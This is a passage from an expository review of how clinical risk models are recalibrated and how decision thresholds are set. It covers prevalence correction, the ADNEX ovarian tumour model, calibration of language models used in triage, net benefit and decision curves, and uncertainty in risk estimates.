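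Isotonic recalibration does not assume a smooth curve, only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose four groups of ten patients, ordered from the lowest scores to the highest, contain 1, 3, 2 and 6 ill people. The third group has fewer ill people than the second, so the method merges them, giving 5 ill out of 20. The four probabilities become 10%, 25%, 25% and 60%. This procedure is called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more patients because each probability is estimated from only the patients in one group.

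Neither method makes a weak model better at separating higher-risk from lower-risk patients. Logistic recalibration with a positive $b$ keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot change the AUROC.

The harder obstacle is the small number of labelled patients. Van Calster and colleagues mention an early rule of thumb that judging calibration requires at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. The test group for SIGMA, the depression model, had 21 people at or above the cut-off. With numbers like these, there would be little evidence that a depression model is calibrated.

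### Correcting for prevalence

Probabilities also go wrong when a model moves to a place where the condition is rarer or commoner. If that is the only difference, there is an exact correction. Bayes' rule says that the odds of illness after seeing a patient's data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The evidence stays the same in the new place, so we can divide out the old starting odds and multiply in the new ones. With prevalence $\pi_0$ where the developers built the model and $\pi$ where the clinic uses it,

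$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose a model from a population where 49% were ill gives a patient a 50% probability of illness. Her odds are 1. To adjust them for a clinic where 10% are ill, we multiply by 0.51/0.49, which gives 1.04, and then by 0.10/0.90, which gives 0.116, or a probability of 10.4%. This makes sense because her original prediction was close to the average in the first population, so her adjusted prediction should be close to the average in the new clinic. A prediction of 90% would become 51%.

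The correction adds the same number, here −2.16, to every prediction on the logit scale, so it is again an intercept shift. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) estimates the shift by choosing it so that the average corrected probability equals the observed share of events in a local pilot group. This requires the group's outcomes, and for an event such as illness within two years, the hospital has to wait two years.

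If a hospital has a good estimate of its own prevalence, it can skip the pilot. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested this on 30 medical image tasks. Ignoring a change in prevalence made the probabilities wrong and the decision threshold suboptimal. Adjusting the models to an estimated prevalence improved decisions without newly labelled images.

The formula depends on the condition looking the same in both places. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that the correction works when only the prevalence of a disease changes. It also works when developers have deliberately added extra ill patients to their training data, as is common for rare conditions. The correction would not be enough for ovarian tumours if a general hospital saw cancers at an earlier stage than the cancer centre did, because the findings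 in patients with cancer would then differ.

### What recalibration did for ADNEX

Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration to ADNEX. They fitted it to the same 894 women on whom they then measured the result, so the ratio, intercept and slope are perfect by construction. The rest of the comparison is more interesting:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
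| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Cancers missed at a 10% cut-off | 20 | 7 |
| False alarms at a 10% cut-off | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy at a 10% cut-off | 79% | 69% |

The probabilities improved, but accuracy fell by ten points. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, but a surgeon who chooses a 10% cut-off has decided that the missed cancer is about nine times worse. The guidance calls such measures improper because incorrect probabilities can score better on them than correct ones. The F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, has the same defect and fell from 0.82 to 0.76. In the simulation, the model that used the true risks had an accuracy of 41% at the 10% cut-off, while one of its distorted versions had 74%.

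Under the guidance, every study of such a model should report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the distribution of predicted probabilities in people with and without the event. For ADNEX, the distribution plot showed that most benign tumours had very low predicted probabilities, while malignant tumours were spread more widely over moderate and high values.

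The ADNEX case also complicates the statisticians' argument. Recalibration caught 13 more cancers but caused 105 more false alarms, and these nearly cancel out if catching one cancer is worth nine false alarms. It changed which operation the cut-off indicated for 118 women, but the total value of the decisions, measured as net benefit, rose only from 0.443 to 0.444.

### Language models in triage

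Language models will output a probability for almost anything, so it is urgent to check whether their probabilities are calibrated. Evidence from triage suggests that they rank patients much better than they estimate risks.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek how likely it was that the patient in a written case needed emergency care. On 576 cases the AUROCs were between 0.95 and 0.99, but most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The AUROCs may also overstate how well the models rank patients, because each underlying case came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex and race, so the 64 emergencies appear to be versions of only four cases.

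*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe product that returns probabilities for a list of named options. TypeSafe says Jev's training aimed at calibrated decisions. At 135 points in 62 patient cases, Jev and four general-purpose models had to choose among self-care, non-urgent care, urgent care and asking for more information. The last row of the table is a baseline that ignored the patient and always gave the frequencies of the four actions in another set of cases as its probabilities.

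| | Right action | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 60% | 0.632 | 0.241 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 57% | 0.630 | 0.133 |
| GPT Luna | 56% | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| Jev | 53% | 0.610 | 0.226 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 0.793 | 0.317 |
| Frequencies only | 36% | 0.730 | 0.009 |

The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all four options, so giving each option 25% scores 0.75. Jev had the lowest Brier score but ranked fourth of five at choosing the action. The baseline used no patient information yet had by far the lowest calibration error, so selecting a triage tool on calibration error alone would mean selecting the baseline.

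Jev also identified only 3 of the 37 points at which the right action was to ask for more information. When asked separately whether the information was sufficient, it caught 36 of the 37, but it also flagged about 54 of the 98 points where no more information was needed.

These are rough figures from a small sample, and the team ran the models with little or no written reasoning and did not recalibrate them. On 453 other conversations, about whether someone needed emergency care, Jev's calibration error was only 0.081. Calibration depends on the task and the patients, so a vendor's figure from another task is a poor guide.

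Verbal confidence has the same problem. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) reports that a model trained to label its diagnoses as low, medium or high confidence was about equally accurate at all three levels. With a different training method, wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 17.4% of all answers to 3.1%, and high-confidence answers were right 82% of the time. The test used 50 cases, each run five times.

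*Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic assistant for Ugandan health centres that runs on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection. Its expected calibration error was 0.275, and calibration was worst for critical conditions, where a wrong number could do most harm. The team therefore made the main output a ranked list of possible diagnoses with severity labels, not probabilities. Ten test cases are far too few to estimate calibration, so the true error could easily be much higher or lower. The caution is still reasonable, because most of the training cases were synthetic and their probabilities came from the team's own clinical knowledge, not from counts of real patients.

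This only partly solves the problem, because the interface also draws a bar beside each diagnosis, with a length proportional to its probability. A clinician who sees one bar four times as long as another will take the lengths to represent risk. A health worker also can't learn from a ranking whether the third diagnosis is likely enough to need a test today.

### Good on average, wrong for a group

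A model can be calibrated across all its patients but miscalibrated for some groups. Flores and colleagues examined the APACHE IV severity score's predictions of death in hospital, using a public set of American intensive care records. The AUROC was noticeably better for African American patients than for white patients, but the probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. Flores and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to generalise from. About 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of patients died, so there were roughly ten deaths among African American patients in every 1,000 records.

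Rothblum and Yona found something similar in data on 2,159 people with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. Their model was well calibrated overall. Its inputs did not include whether a patient had suffered hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) before or at admission, and it was much less well calibrated for patients who had. At some cut-offs, a doctor would have made better decisions about those patients without the model.

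Statisticians accept this objection and respond by also checking calibration in subgroups. Van Calster and colleagues draw separate plots for premenopausal and postmenopausal women. Other researchers have developed multicalibration, which adjusts a model until its calibration errors are small in many overlapping groups at once. Both approaches require more data. A hospital that needs 100 events to judge calibration overall needs about 100 in each group it wants to judge separately.

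Even a calibrated score can group together patients with very different risks. Suppose 1,000 people all get a score of 10%, but half have a true risk of 2% and the other half 18%. The model is calibrated, but no adjustment of its output can separate the two halves, because they have the same score. Recalibration also couldn't separate the sepsis patients who had equal severity scores but very different death rates. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, call the resulting loss "grouping loss". They derive formulas that estimate how much of the harm to a model's decisions comes from miscalibration, which recalibration can fix, and how much comes from grouping loss, which requires further training.

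### Moving the cut-off instead

If a model ranks patients correctly but gives the wrong probabilities, a clinic might move the cut-off instead of correcting the probabilities. Flores and colleagues point out that a single yes-or-no decision needs calibration only at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, it is enough that people above it have a risk of more than 10% and people below it have less. The distorted model in the simulation had probabilities that were off by 47 points, but it left everyone on the correct side of 10%, so its net benefit at that cut-off was identical to that of the model with the true probabilities.

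ADNEX fits the argument too. Van Calster and colleagues looked for the cut-off with the lowest weighted total of errors, counting each missed cancer as nine false alarms. It was 6% for the original model and 15% for the recalibrated one, and the lowest total was the same for both. Yamin and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off this way for language models in triage. A hospital would have its clinicians review a modest sample of cases and then choose the cut-off that works best on them. This can make up for systematic miscalibration as long as the relation between the model's estimates and real outcomes stays stable.

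Rothblum and Yona ask what a clinic should do when it expects some miscalibration but doesn't know its direction. They look for the cut-off that limits the worst possible loss. If the right cut-off for a calibrated model is $t$, and the predictions may be off by up to $\alpha$ at any level, then for small values of $t$ the safest cut-off is

$$\hat{t} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le \alpha/2 \\ 2t - \alpha & \text{if } \alpha/2 \le t \le \alpha \\ t & \text{if } t \ge \alpha \end{cases}$$

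with a mirror image of the rule near 100%. A low cut-off means that missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, so the rule leans towards treating. With a cut-off of 5% and possible errors of 6 points, the clinic should treat from 4%. With possible errors of 8 points it should treat from 2%, and with 10 points it should treat everyone, in which case it has no use for the model. In the brain-injury data, a related rule for average error, set to expect an error of 0.2, practically removed the harm to patients with hypoxia. When the model had plenty of training data, though, expecting an error that large threw away much of the model's value.

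The rule uses the size of the error but not its direction. ADNEX had an average calibration error of 0.091, so the rule would leave a 10% cut-off unchanged. The women's outcomes showed that the model was underestimating risk and that a 6% cut-off would have been better.

Statisticians can reply that moving a cut-off fixes only one decision. Surgeons don't agree on one cut-off for ADNEX, and a referring doctor may want yet another. Each cut-off would need its own adjustment, while a calibrated probability would work for all of them. A patient who asks about her chance of cancer also needs an accurate number, and she can't get one from a 6% cut-off that works like a 10% or 15% one. Moving the cut-off doesn't save much work either, because it takes local patients with known outcomes. When the error is mostly a shift, as it was for ADNEX, a hospital could use the same patients to estimate the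 size of the shift and correct every prediction.

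## The view that thresholds must follow from the harm of each error

Recalibrating ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, and moving its cut-off both start from a surgeon's choice to do the advanced operation at a 10% risk of cancer. Decision analysts ask why the surgeon should choose 10%. Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, gave the general answer in 1975 by working out how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. This threshold depends on how much treatment helps people who have the disease and how much it harms people who don't, so data on who is ill are not enough to set it.

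### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a doctor has no more tests to order and must either treat a patient or leave them alone. The patient is ill or well, so there are four possible results, each with a value (its "utility"). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, go through the original derivation, which needs only two differences between these values. The benefit $B$ is how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it. The harm $H$ is how much worse off a well patient is with treatment than without it. For a patient whose probability of being ill is $p$, treating rather than doing nothing is worth

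$$pB - (1-p)H$$

This is zero when the expected benefit equals the expected harm, which happens at the threshold

$$t = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

The doctor should treat above $t$ and hold back below it.

Rothblum and Yona quote values for colorectal cancer that show how to calculate a threshold. Missing a cancer scores −100. Finding one scores −11, because early treatment doesn't save everyone and the investigation has risks. Investigating a healthy person scores −1, for the chance of bleeding or a perforated colon, and leaving a healthy person alone scores 0. Investigation therefore has a benefit of 89 for someone with cancer and a harm of 1 for someone without it, so the doctor should investigate anyone with a risk above 1 in 90, or about 1.1%.

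$B$ measures how much treatment helps ill people, which is usually less than the harm the disease does. If treatment did nothing for them, $B$ would be zero and the threshold would be 100%, however bad the disease. The Canadian task force's argument against depression screening similarly puts $B$ close to zero.

The same reasoning works for drugs that prevent an event. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of the people who take it a stroke or a serious bleed. If the side effects are as bad as the heart attacks, the drug is worth taking once the risk of a heart attack reaches 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. A drug twice as effective would be worth taking at 5%. When the two harms are equally bad, the threshold is the risk of serious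 side effects divided by the relative reduction in events.

Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for the patient's own values. Someone who dreads a stroke twice as much as a heart attack should want a threshold twice as high. They also describe an easy mistake with predicted events, such as a second blood clot in a patient who has already had one. If the analyst uses the chance of another clot both as the probability of disease and as the measure of how bad untreated disease is, the clot counts twice and the threshold comes out too high. They suspect this is one reason doctors' actual thresholds differ from those the theory recommends. Another is that people don't simply maximise expected value, and may care a lot about avoiding regret.

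### Where 10% comes from in ovarian surgery

Rearranging the formula gives $B/H = (1-t)/t$, so every threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors. A surgeon who uses the 10% threshold for ADNEX will accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each needed one. Clinicians gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds ranging from 5%, which allows up to 19 needless operations for each needed one, to 40%, which allows up to three for every two. The most cautious of these clinicians therefore valued treating a cancer properly, relative to a needless operation, almost 13 times as highly as the least cautious.

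Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how to calculate a threshold instead of asking for one. They estimate what percentage of women would die or suffer severe illness after each result:

- 95% after a missed cancer, because of the delay and because a general surgeon or gynaecologist would operate
- 15% after a cancer that doctors find and treat
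- 5% after needless surgery on a benign tumour
- 0% after a benign tumour that nobody operates on

The benefit is 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm is 5, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

The accuracy of the calculation depends on these four estimates. If needless surgery severely harmed 10% of women instead of 5%, the threshold would be 11%. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures for costs and benefits are rarely available and may not hold in another place or a few years later.

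A simpler method is to ask how many needless interventions someone would accept to find one case. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist who wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. Another urologist might set a lower threshold for a young father who badly wants any lethal cancer found early. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, want researchers to agree on a range of thresholds with clinicians and patient groups before they analyse the data. Patients' views matter because doctors and patients tend to differ on how bad an outcome is. The 5% to 40% range for ADNEX came from clinicians, and women facing the operation might well give a different one.

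The 10% ovarian threshold may also have been chosen because it is a round number. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* warns that choosing a cut-off because it is memorable adds risk for patients who fall between it and the best cut-off. For ADNEX the effect seems small. By Wynants and colleagues' figures, lowering the threshold from 10% to 6% would find about 4 more cancers per 1,000 women and cause about 53 more needless operations. That is a net gain if missing a cancer is 16 times as bad as operating needlessly.

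### The cut-off belongs to the action

A single predicted probability can have several thresholds, because the same patient may face several decisions. Invasive surgery needs a higher threshold than an MRI scan. *Preparing for the bedside*, which adapted a model of postpartum depression for use in a health system, set a low cut-off on the grounds that following up a woman who turned out to be well would do her little harm.

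A false alarm can also be the worse error. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital among neurocritical care patients. At the cut-off its developers tested on outside patients, nearly 70% of those it classed as high risk lived to leave hospital. A 30% risk of dying justifies closer monitoring, but withdrawing life support would need a threshold close to 100%, and the developers say that nobody should use their cut-off to limit treatment.

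### Net benefit

A threshold lets an analyst put both kinds of error on one scale. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed the standard way of doing this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Of $n$ patients assessed, the tool flags some who are ill (true positives, TP) and some who are well (false positives, FP). Its net benefit at threshold $t$ is

$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

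The last factor is the exchange rate again, now expressed as the fraction of a true positive that one false positive cancels out. At a 10% threshold, it is 1/9. A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding 5 ill people per 100 assessed with no false positives.

The comparison that matters is with what the clinic could do without the tool, which usually means acting on everyone or on no one. Acting on no one always has a net benefit of 0. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, the tool flagged 60 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 well ones. Suppose the action is a review by a clinician. At a threshold of 10%, the tool's net benefit is 0.060 − 0.090/9 = 0.050, and that of reviewing everyone is 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0. The other thresholds work the same way:

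| Threshold | Needless reviews worth one found case | Tool | Review everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.058 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.038 | −0.125 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0 | −0.500 |

A decision curve plots these columns, with the threshold along the bottom and net benefit up the side. The tool's line and the line for reviewing everyone cross at 4.7%. Below that threshold, where missing a case is worse than about 20 needless reviews, the clinic does better by ignoring the tool and reviewing all 1,000 people.

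The 4.7% is the false omission rate, the share of ill people among those the tool left unflagged (40 of 850). Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves that a tool beats acting on everyone exactly when this rate is below the threshold. If a clinic would review anyone with a 2% chance of being ill, it should also review a group in which 4.7% are ill. Similarly, a tool beats acting on no one exactly when its positive predictive value, the share of ill people among the flagged, is above the threshold. For this tool that share is 40%, so it is worth using at thresholds between 4.7% and 40%. Hoessly also uses these rules to explain why miscalibration is harmful. A model that underestimates risk leaves too many ill people unflagged and can do worse than acting on everyone, while one that overestimates risk flags too many well people and can do worse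 than acting on no one.

The clinic's tool fails at low thresholds because its cut-off is fixed. If the clinic instead used the PHQ-9 with a cut-off of 5, the net benefit at a 2% threshold would be 0.086, slightly higher than that of reviewing everyone.

ADNEX did only slightly better than the simple strategy of giving every woman the advanced operation. At a 10% risk threshold, its net benefit among the 894 women was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating on all of them. The simple strategy scored well because almost half the women had cancer and a missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations. The difference is easier to judge when converted into operations. Using the model spared 296 women with benign tumours the advanced operation but missed 20 cancers, which offset 180 of the operations avoided. The net gain was 116 needless advanced operations avoided, or 13 per 100 women.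 Vickers and colleagues recommend reporting the result in this form wherever the usual practice is to intervene on everyone.

A model's predictions do not always improve treatment decisions. Riley and colleagues test a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. It has an AUROC of 0.71, but using it to decide whom to treat is no better than treating every patient if the risk threshold for treatment is below 38%.

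### How big a gain is enough

In classical decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, however small its lead. Vickers and colleagues defend this with the example of a commuter choosing between two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. The commuter should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Hoessly disagrees in part and wants confidence bands on decision curves, because observed net benefit varies from one sample to the next.

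Both are right, but about different decisions. A clinic that already has two free tools must use one or neither, and it has only the best estimate to guide it. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool can also wait for a larger study, and Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals help show whether more research is needed.

The basic formula leaves out the time and effort of using a tool. To account for these, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients it would be worth putting through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the tool's net benefit. If clinicians answered 200, the reduction would be 0.005, which is larger than the tool's advantage over reviewing everyone at a 5% threshold (less than 0.003).

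Decision curve analysis is still rare in some fields. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine-learning models for cardiac surgery, found that few studies there use it, and that in a large comparison on a national database the gain over the established risk score was modest. Newer studies in other fields do report net benefit. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* describes a model that predicts a complication of aortic aneurysm repair. At a 20% threshold, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients, and 5.9 in patients from a later period, compared with −4.0 for treating everyone.

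### Two thresholds and three bands

Most triage has more than two outcomes. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their model to a doctor who can order a test before deciding whether to treat, which gives two thresholds. Below the testing threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the test-treatment threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and between them the doctor should test first.

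Suppose the test has sensitivity $\text{Se}$ and specificity $\text{Sp}$ and does a small harm $c$ to everyone who has it. Comparing the expected values as before gives

$$t_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1-\text{Sp})H + c}{\text{Se}\,B + (1-\text{Sp})H} \qquad t_{\text{treat}} = \frac{\text{Sp}\,H - c}{\text{Sp}\,H + (1-\text{Se})B}$$

Without a test, a treatment with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1 would have a threshold of 10%. If a test is 90% sensitive and 90% specific and does a tenth as much harm as needless treatment, the doctor should test when the probability of disease is between 2.4% and 44%. If the test did half as much harm as needless treatment, the range would shrink to between 7% and 22%. If it did more than about 0.7 times as much harm, the range would disappear, and the doctor would use the single threshold of 10%.

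In a clinic that uses a severity model, the test for patients in the middle band could be a phone call or a diagnostic interview. The band's edges depend on the harm of each error and on how good the test is. A patient whose risk is 10% belongs in the band even if that estimate is certain, so this band differs from one for cases where the model's estimate is uncertain.

Risk bands lose information, as a yes-or-no cut-off does. Wynants and colleagues accept that loss in emergency medicine, where staff have no time to deliberate. They prefer to give the probability itself where doctor and patient decide together, such as when a couple with fertility problems wants to know their chance of pregnancy.

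### When staff are short

All of this assumes that the clinic can act on everyone above the threshold. Suppose it can review only 100 people, and the tool flags 150. If staff choose 100 of the flagged people at random, they will see 40 ill people and 60 well ones, and at a 10% threshold the net benefit drops from 0.050 to 0.033. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call this reduced figure the realized net benefit and calculate it for a hypothetical model that decides who gets one of three free intensive care beds. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers part of the loss, but each false positive then reduces the net benefit by more.

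A shortage of places can also change which strategy is best. At a 2% threshold, reviewing everyone had a higher net benefit than using the tool, but a clinic with only 100 places can't review everyone. Reviewing 100 people at random would give a net benefit of 0.008, while reviewing 100 of the flagged people would give 0.039, so using the tool is now much better.

Wynants and colleagues deal with shortages through the harm side of the formula. Where waiting lists for specialists are long, each false positive delays treatment for someone who needs it, so $H$ is larger and the threshold higher. Other researchers simply fix the number of places. *Beyond predictive metrics* simulates a provider who each day sees the two highest-ranked patients not already seen, to prevent return visits to an emergency department in Los Angeles. Here capacity sets the cut-off, and the cut-off in turn sets the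 workload:

$$\text{alerts per shift} = \text{patients per shift} \times \left[\text{Se} \times \pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the share of patients who are ill. With 40 patients a shift, the clinic's tool would raise 6 alerts.

The harm calculation is still useful when staffing limits set the threshold, because it shows how much harm the shortage does. If a lack of staff forces the clinic to raise its PHQ-9 cut-off from 10 to 15, it avoids only about 3.4 needless reviews for each extra ill person it misses. A clinic that considers a missed case as bad as nine needless reviews has a good argument for more staff.

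### The dispute over how to choose a cut-off

Many researchers choose cut-offs without weighing the harm of each error. One common method is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Another is to fix a minimum sensitivity, such as 80% or 90%, and take the highest cut-off that reaches it. Van Calster and colleagues, writing for the STRATOS initiative, say neither method has a basis in decision theory.

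The case against the Youden index follows from the formula for net benefit. The index multiplied by the prevalence equals the net benefit at a threshold equal to the prevalence. So anyone who maximises the index accepts an exchange rate between found cases and false alarms that is set by the prevalence, rather than choosing one. A found case is worth 9 false alarms where 10% of patients are ill, 2.3 where 30% are ill and 49 where 2% are ill, even though a missed patient suffers just as much in all three places.

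Choosing the cut-off with the fewest errors has a similar flaw. For ADNEX, Wynants and colleagues found that this cut-off was 31%. In their data, where 41% of the women had cancer, using 31% instead of 6% would miss about 41 more cancers per 1,000 women and avoid about 142 needless operations. That is about 3.5 needless operations avoided for each additional cancer missed, although they estimated that finding one cancer was worth 16 needless operations. A cut-off chosen from the data can also change with a different sample of patients.

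One advantage of the Youden index is that a developer can calculate it without knowing anything about the clinic. It is also a fair summary of how well a test separates ill people from well ones. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, treat the index as a measure of accuracy and the decision curve as a measure of usefulness, which is about right.

Requiring a minimum sensitivity is harder to dismiss. In *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, Rahimi, Wiens and colleagues (2026) used a one-minute recording from a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen, to predict which children with a suspected infection would die. They set the cut-off to reach a sensitivity of at least 80%, so that the model would identify most of the children at high risk while limiting needless interventions. They also ran a decision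 curve. A minimum sensitivity is easy to explain to staff, hospitals can check that they are meeting it, and researchers can set it without putting a number on the harm of a child's death.

But the same gain in sensitivity brings more false alarms for each extra ill person found where fewer people are ill. In the clinic where 100 of 1,000 people are ill, lowering the PHQ-9 cut-off from 15 to 10 raises sensitivity from 52% to 81% and adds about 3.4 false alarms for each extra ill person found. In a clinic where only 20 in 1,000 are ill, the same change adds about 19. Someone who would accept nine false alarms to find one more ill person should lower the cut-off in the first clinic but not the second, whereas a rule requiring at least 80% sensitivity would lower it in both.

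Romero-Brufau and colleagues, who study scores that warn of deterioration in hospital patients, ask for both the sensitivity and a measure of workload at every plausible cut-off. The workload measure could be the number of alerts a day or the number of patients staff must assess to find one who is deteriorating. They compare two hypothetical scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93, catches 85% of deteriorations and raises 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, or about five per eight-hour shift. The second has an AUROC of 0.88, catches 70% and raises 6 alerts a day per 100 patients, or two per shift. They prefer the second because it is more manageable.

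A decision analyst would weigh the extra alerts against the extra patients caught. If about 2 in 100 patients deteriorate each day, as they do on general wards, the first score produces more than 30 extra false alerts for each extra patient it catches. That might be worthwhile when a false alert leads to a brief bedside check and a missed patient may die. The best reply on the early-warning side is that some false alerts do more harm than others. Net benefit gives the same weight to the first false alert of a shift and the tenth, but by the tenth, staff may have stopped responding properly, which makes the true alerts less useful too. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think there can also be too few alerts, because staff become unfamiliar with the response. They suggest adjusting the threshold once a score is in use until the number of alerts is right.

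The two camps need the same data. If a study reports sensitivity, alerts and prevalence at each cut-off, a clinic can work out the net benefit at any threshold and so apply its own judgement of the harm of each error. Hoessly warns that a net benefit reported alone is arbitrary if nobody has tied its threshold to a real decision.

### What this means for AI triage

Ashour's (2026) systematic review of AI triage, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, pooled four studies of models that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.874, but the studies differed so much that the AUROC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models had AUROCs 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternatives.

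The review estimated the effect on patients by modelling scenarios with assumed prevalences and thresholds. In these scenarios, AI triage missed 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but led to 45 to 120 more false escalations, in which staff treat a patient as more urgent than they are. The least favourable combination is 120 false escalations for 12 more patients found, or 10 to 1. By the decision analysts' reasoning, AI triage would be worthwhile even then if missing a critical illness is more than 10 times as bad as a needless escalation, which most emergency doctors would probably accept. A department with 200 visits a day would have about one to two and a half more false escalations a day.

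These are projections that no hospital has observed. Many of the underlying studies reported calibration poorly or left out results at particular thresholds, and Ashour concludes that a high AUROC doesn't establish that AI triage is better at the thresholds that matter in a clinic. A department that wanted to use the 10 to 1 figure would first have to count the patients its own model flags and misses at the threshold it plans to use.

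## The view that the model must be able to say it is unsure

Suppose that 2,400 of 10,000 past patients like Anna died within a month, as did 6 of 25 past patients like Ben. A model could reasonably give both a 24% risk. Anna's true risk is almost certainly between 23% and 25%, but Ben's could be from about 11% to 43%. Many machine-learning researchers think a safe tool should report this difference, abstain on cases like Ben's, and pass them to a person.

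The difference matters when the clinic can order a test or ask a colleague before deciding. A closer look at Ben's case may well show that his risk is far from 24%, while Anna's estimate is unlikely to change unless someone finds something the model's inputs leave out. If the clinic must decide today and treats everyone with a risk above 20%, the difference doesn't matter, because 24% is the best guess for both patients and both should get treatment.

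### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even if Anna's estimated risk of 24% is exactly right, we don't know whether she will be one of the 24 in every 100 who die. Statisticians call this outcome uncertainty "aleatoric". Data from more patients like her won't reduce it, though a new input such as a blood test might. Ben has the same outcome uncertainty, but his risk estimate is also in doubt. This model uncertainty, or "epistemic" uncertainty, would shrink with more data on patients like him.

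Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show how large model uncertainty can be. They built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, using the same method and candidate inputs. One used 40,830 patients and the other a random 500 of them, of whom 35 had died. The model built on 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know how uncertain the estimate was.

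Accounting for model uncertainty can also change the best estimate. In another of their examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives him a risk of 5.1%. Averaging over the range of risks that the data support gives 4.7%, so by his own standard he should skip the biopsy.

Riley and colleagues want developers to report the uncertainty in every model's estimates, though they don't think doctors should always pass it on to patients. This uncertainty also shows which patients the training data represent poorly. Riley and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy in which the estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

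### Measuring model uncertainty

The bootstrap simulates recruiting a different set of patients. From a group of 500, the analyst draws 500 at random with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then rebuilds the model from scratch on this sample and uses it to estimate Ben's risk. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 estimates, and the middle 95% of them form his interval. The method works for any kind of model, but rebuilding a large neural network 1,000 times takes a lot of computation.

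A deep ensemble needs less computation. Developers train perhaps five networks from different random starting points and measure how much their answers differ. Bayesian methods start from a range of plausible values for the model's parameters, narrow it using the data, and calculate the range of risks that the remaining values imply. An exact calculation is rarely feasible for a neural network, so researchers approximate it, often with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different answer each time the network runs on the same patient.

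None of these methods can detect a problem that all the training patients share. If a model is trained on one hospital's records, the bootstrap shows how its estimates would vary if it were trained on different patients from that hospital, but gives no information about other hospitals. Riley and colleagues add that the model must be well calibrated, or the interval will surround the wrong number.

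Many systems use a simpler measure, the entropy of the predicted probability. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, it is

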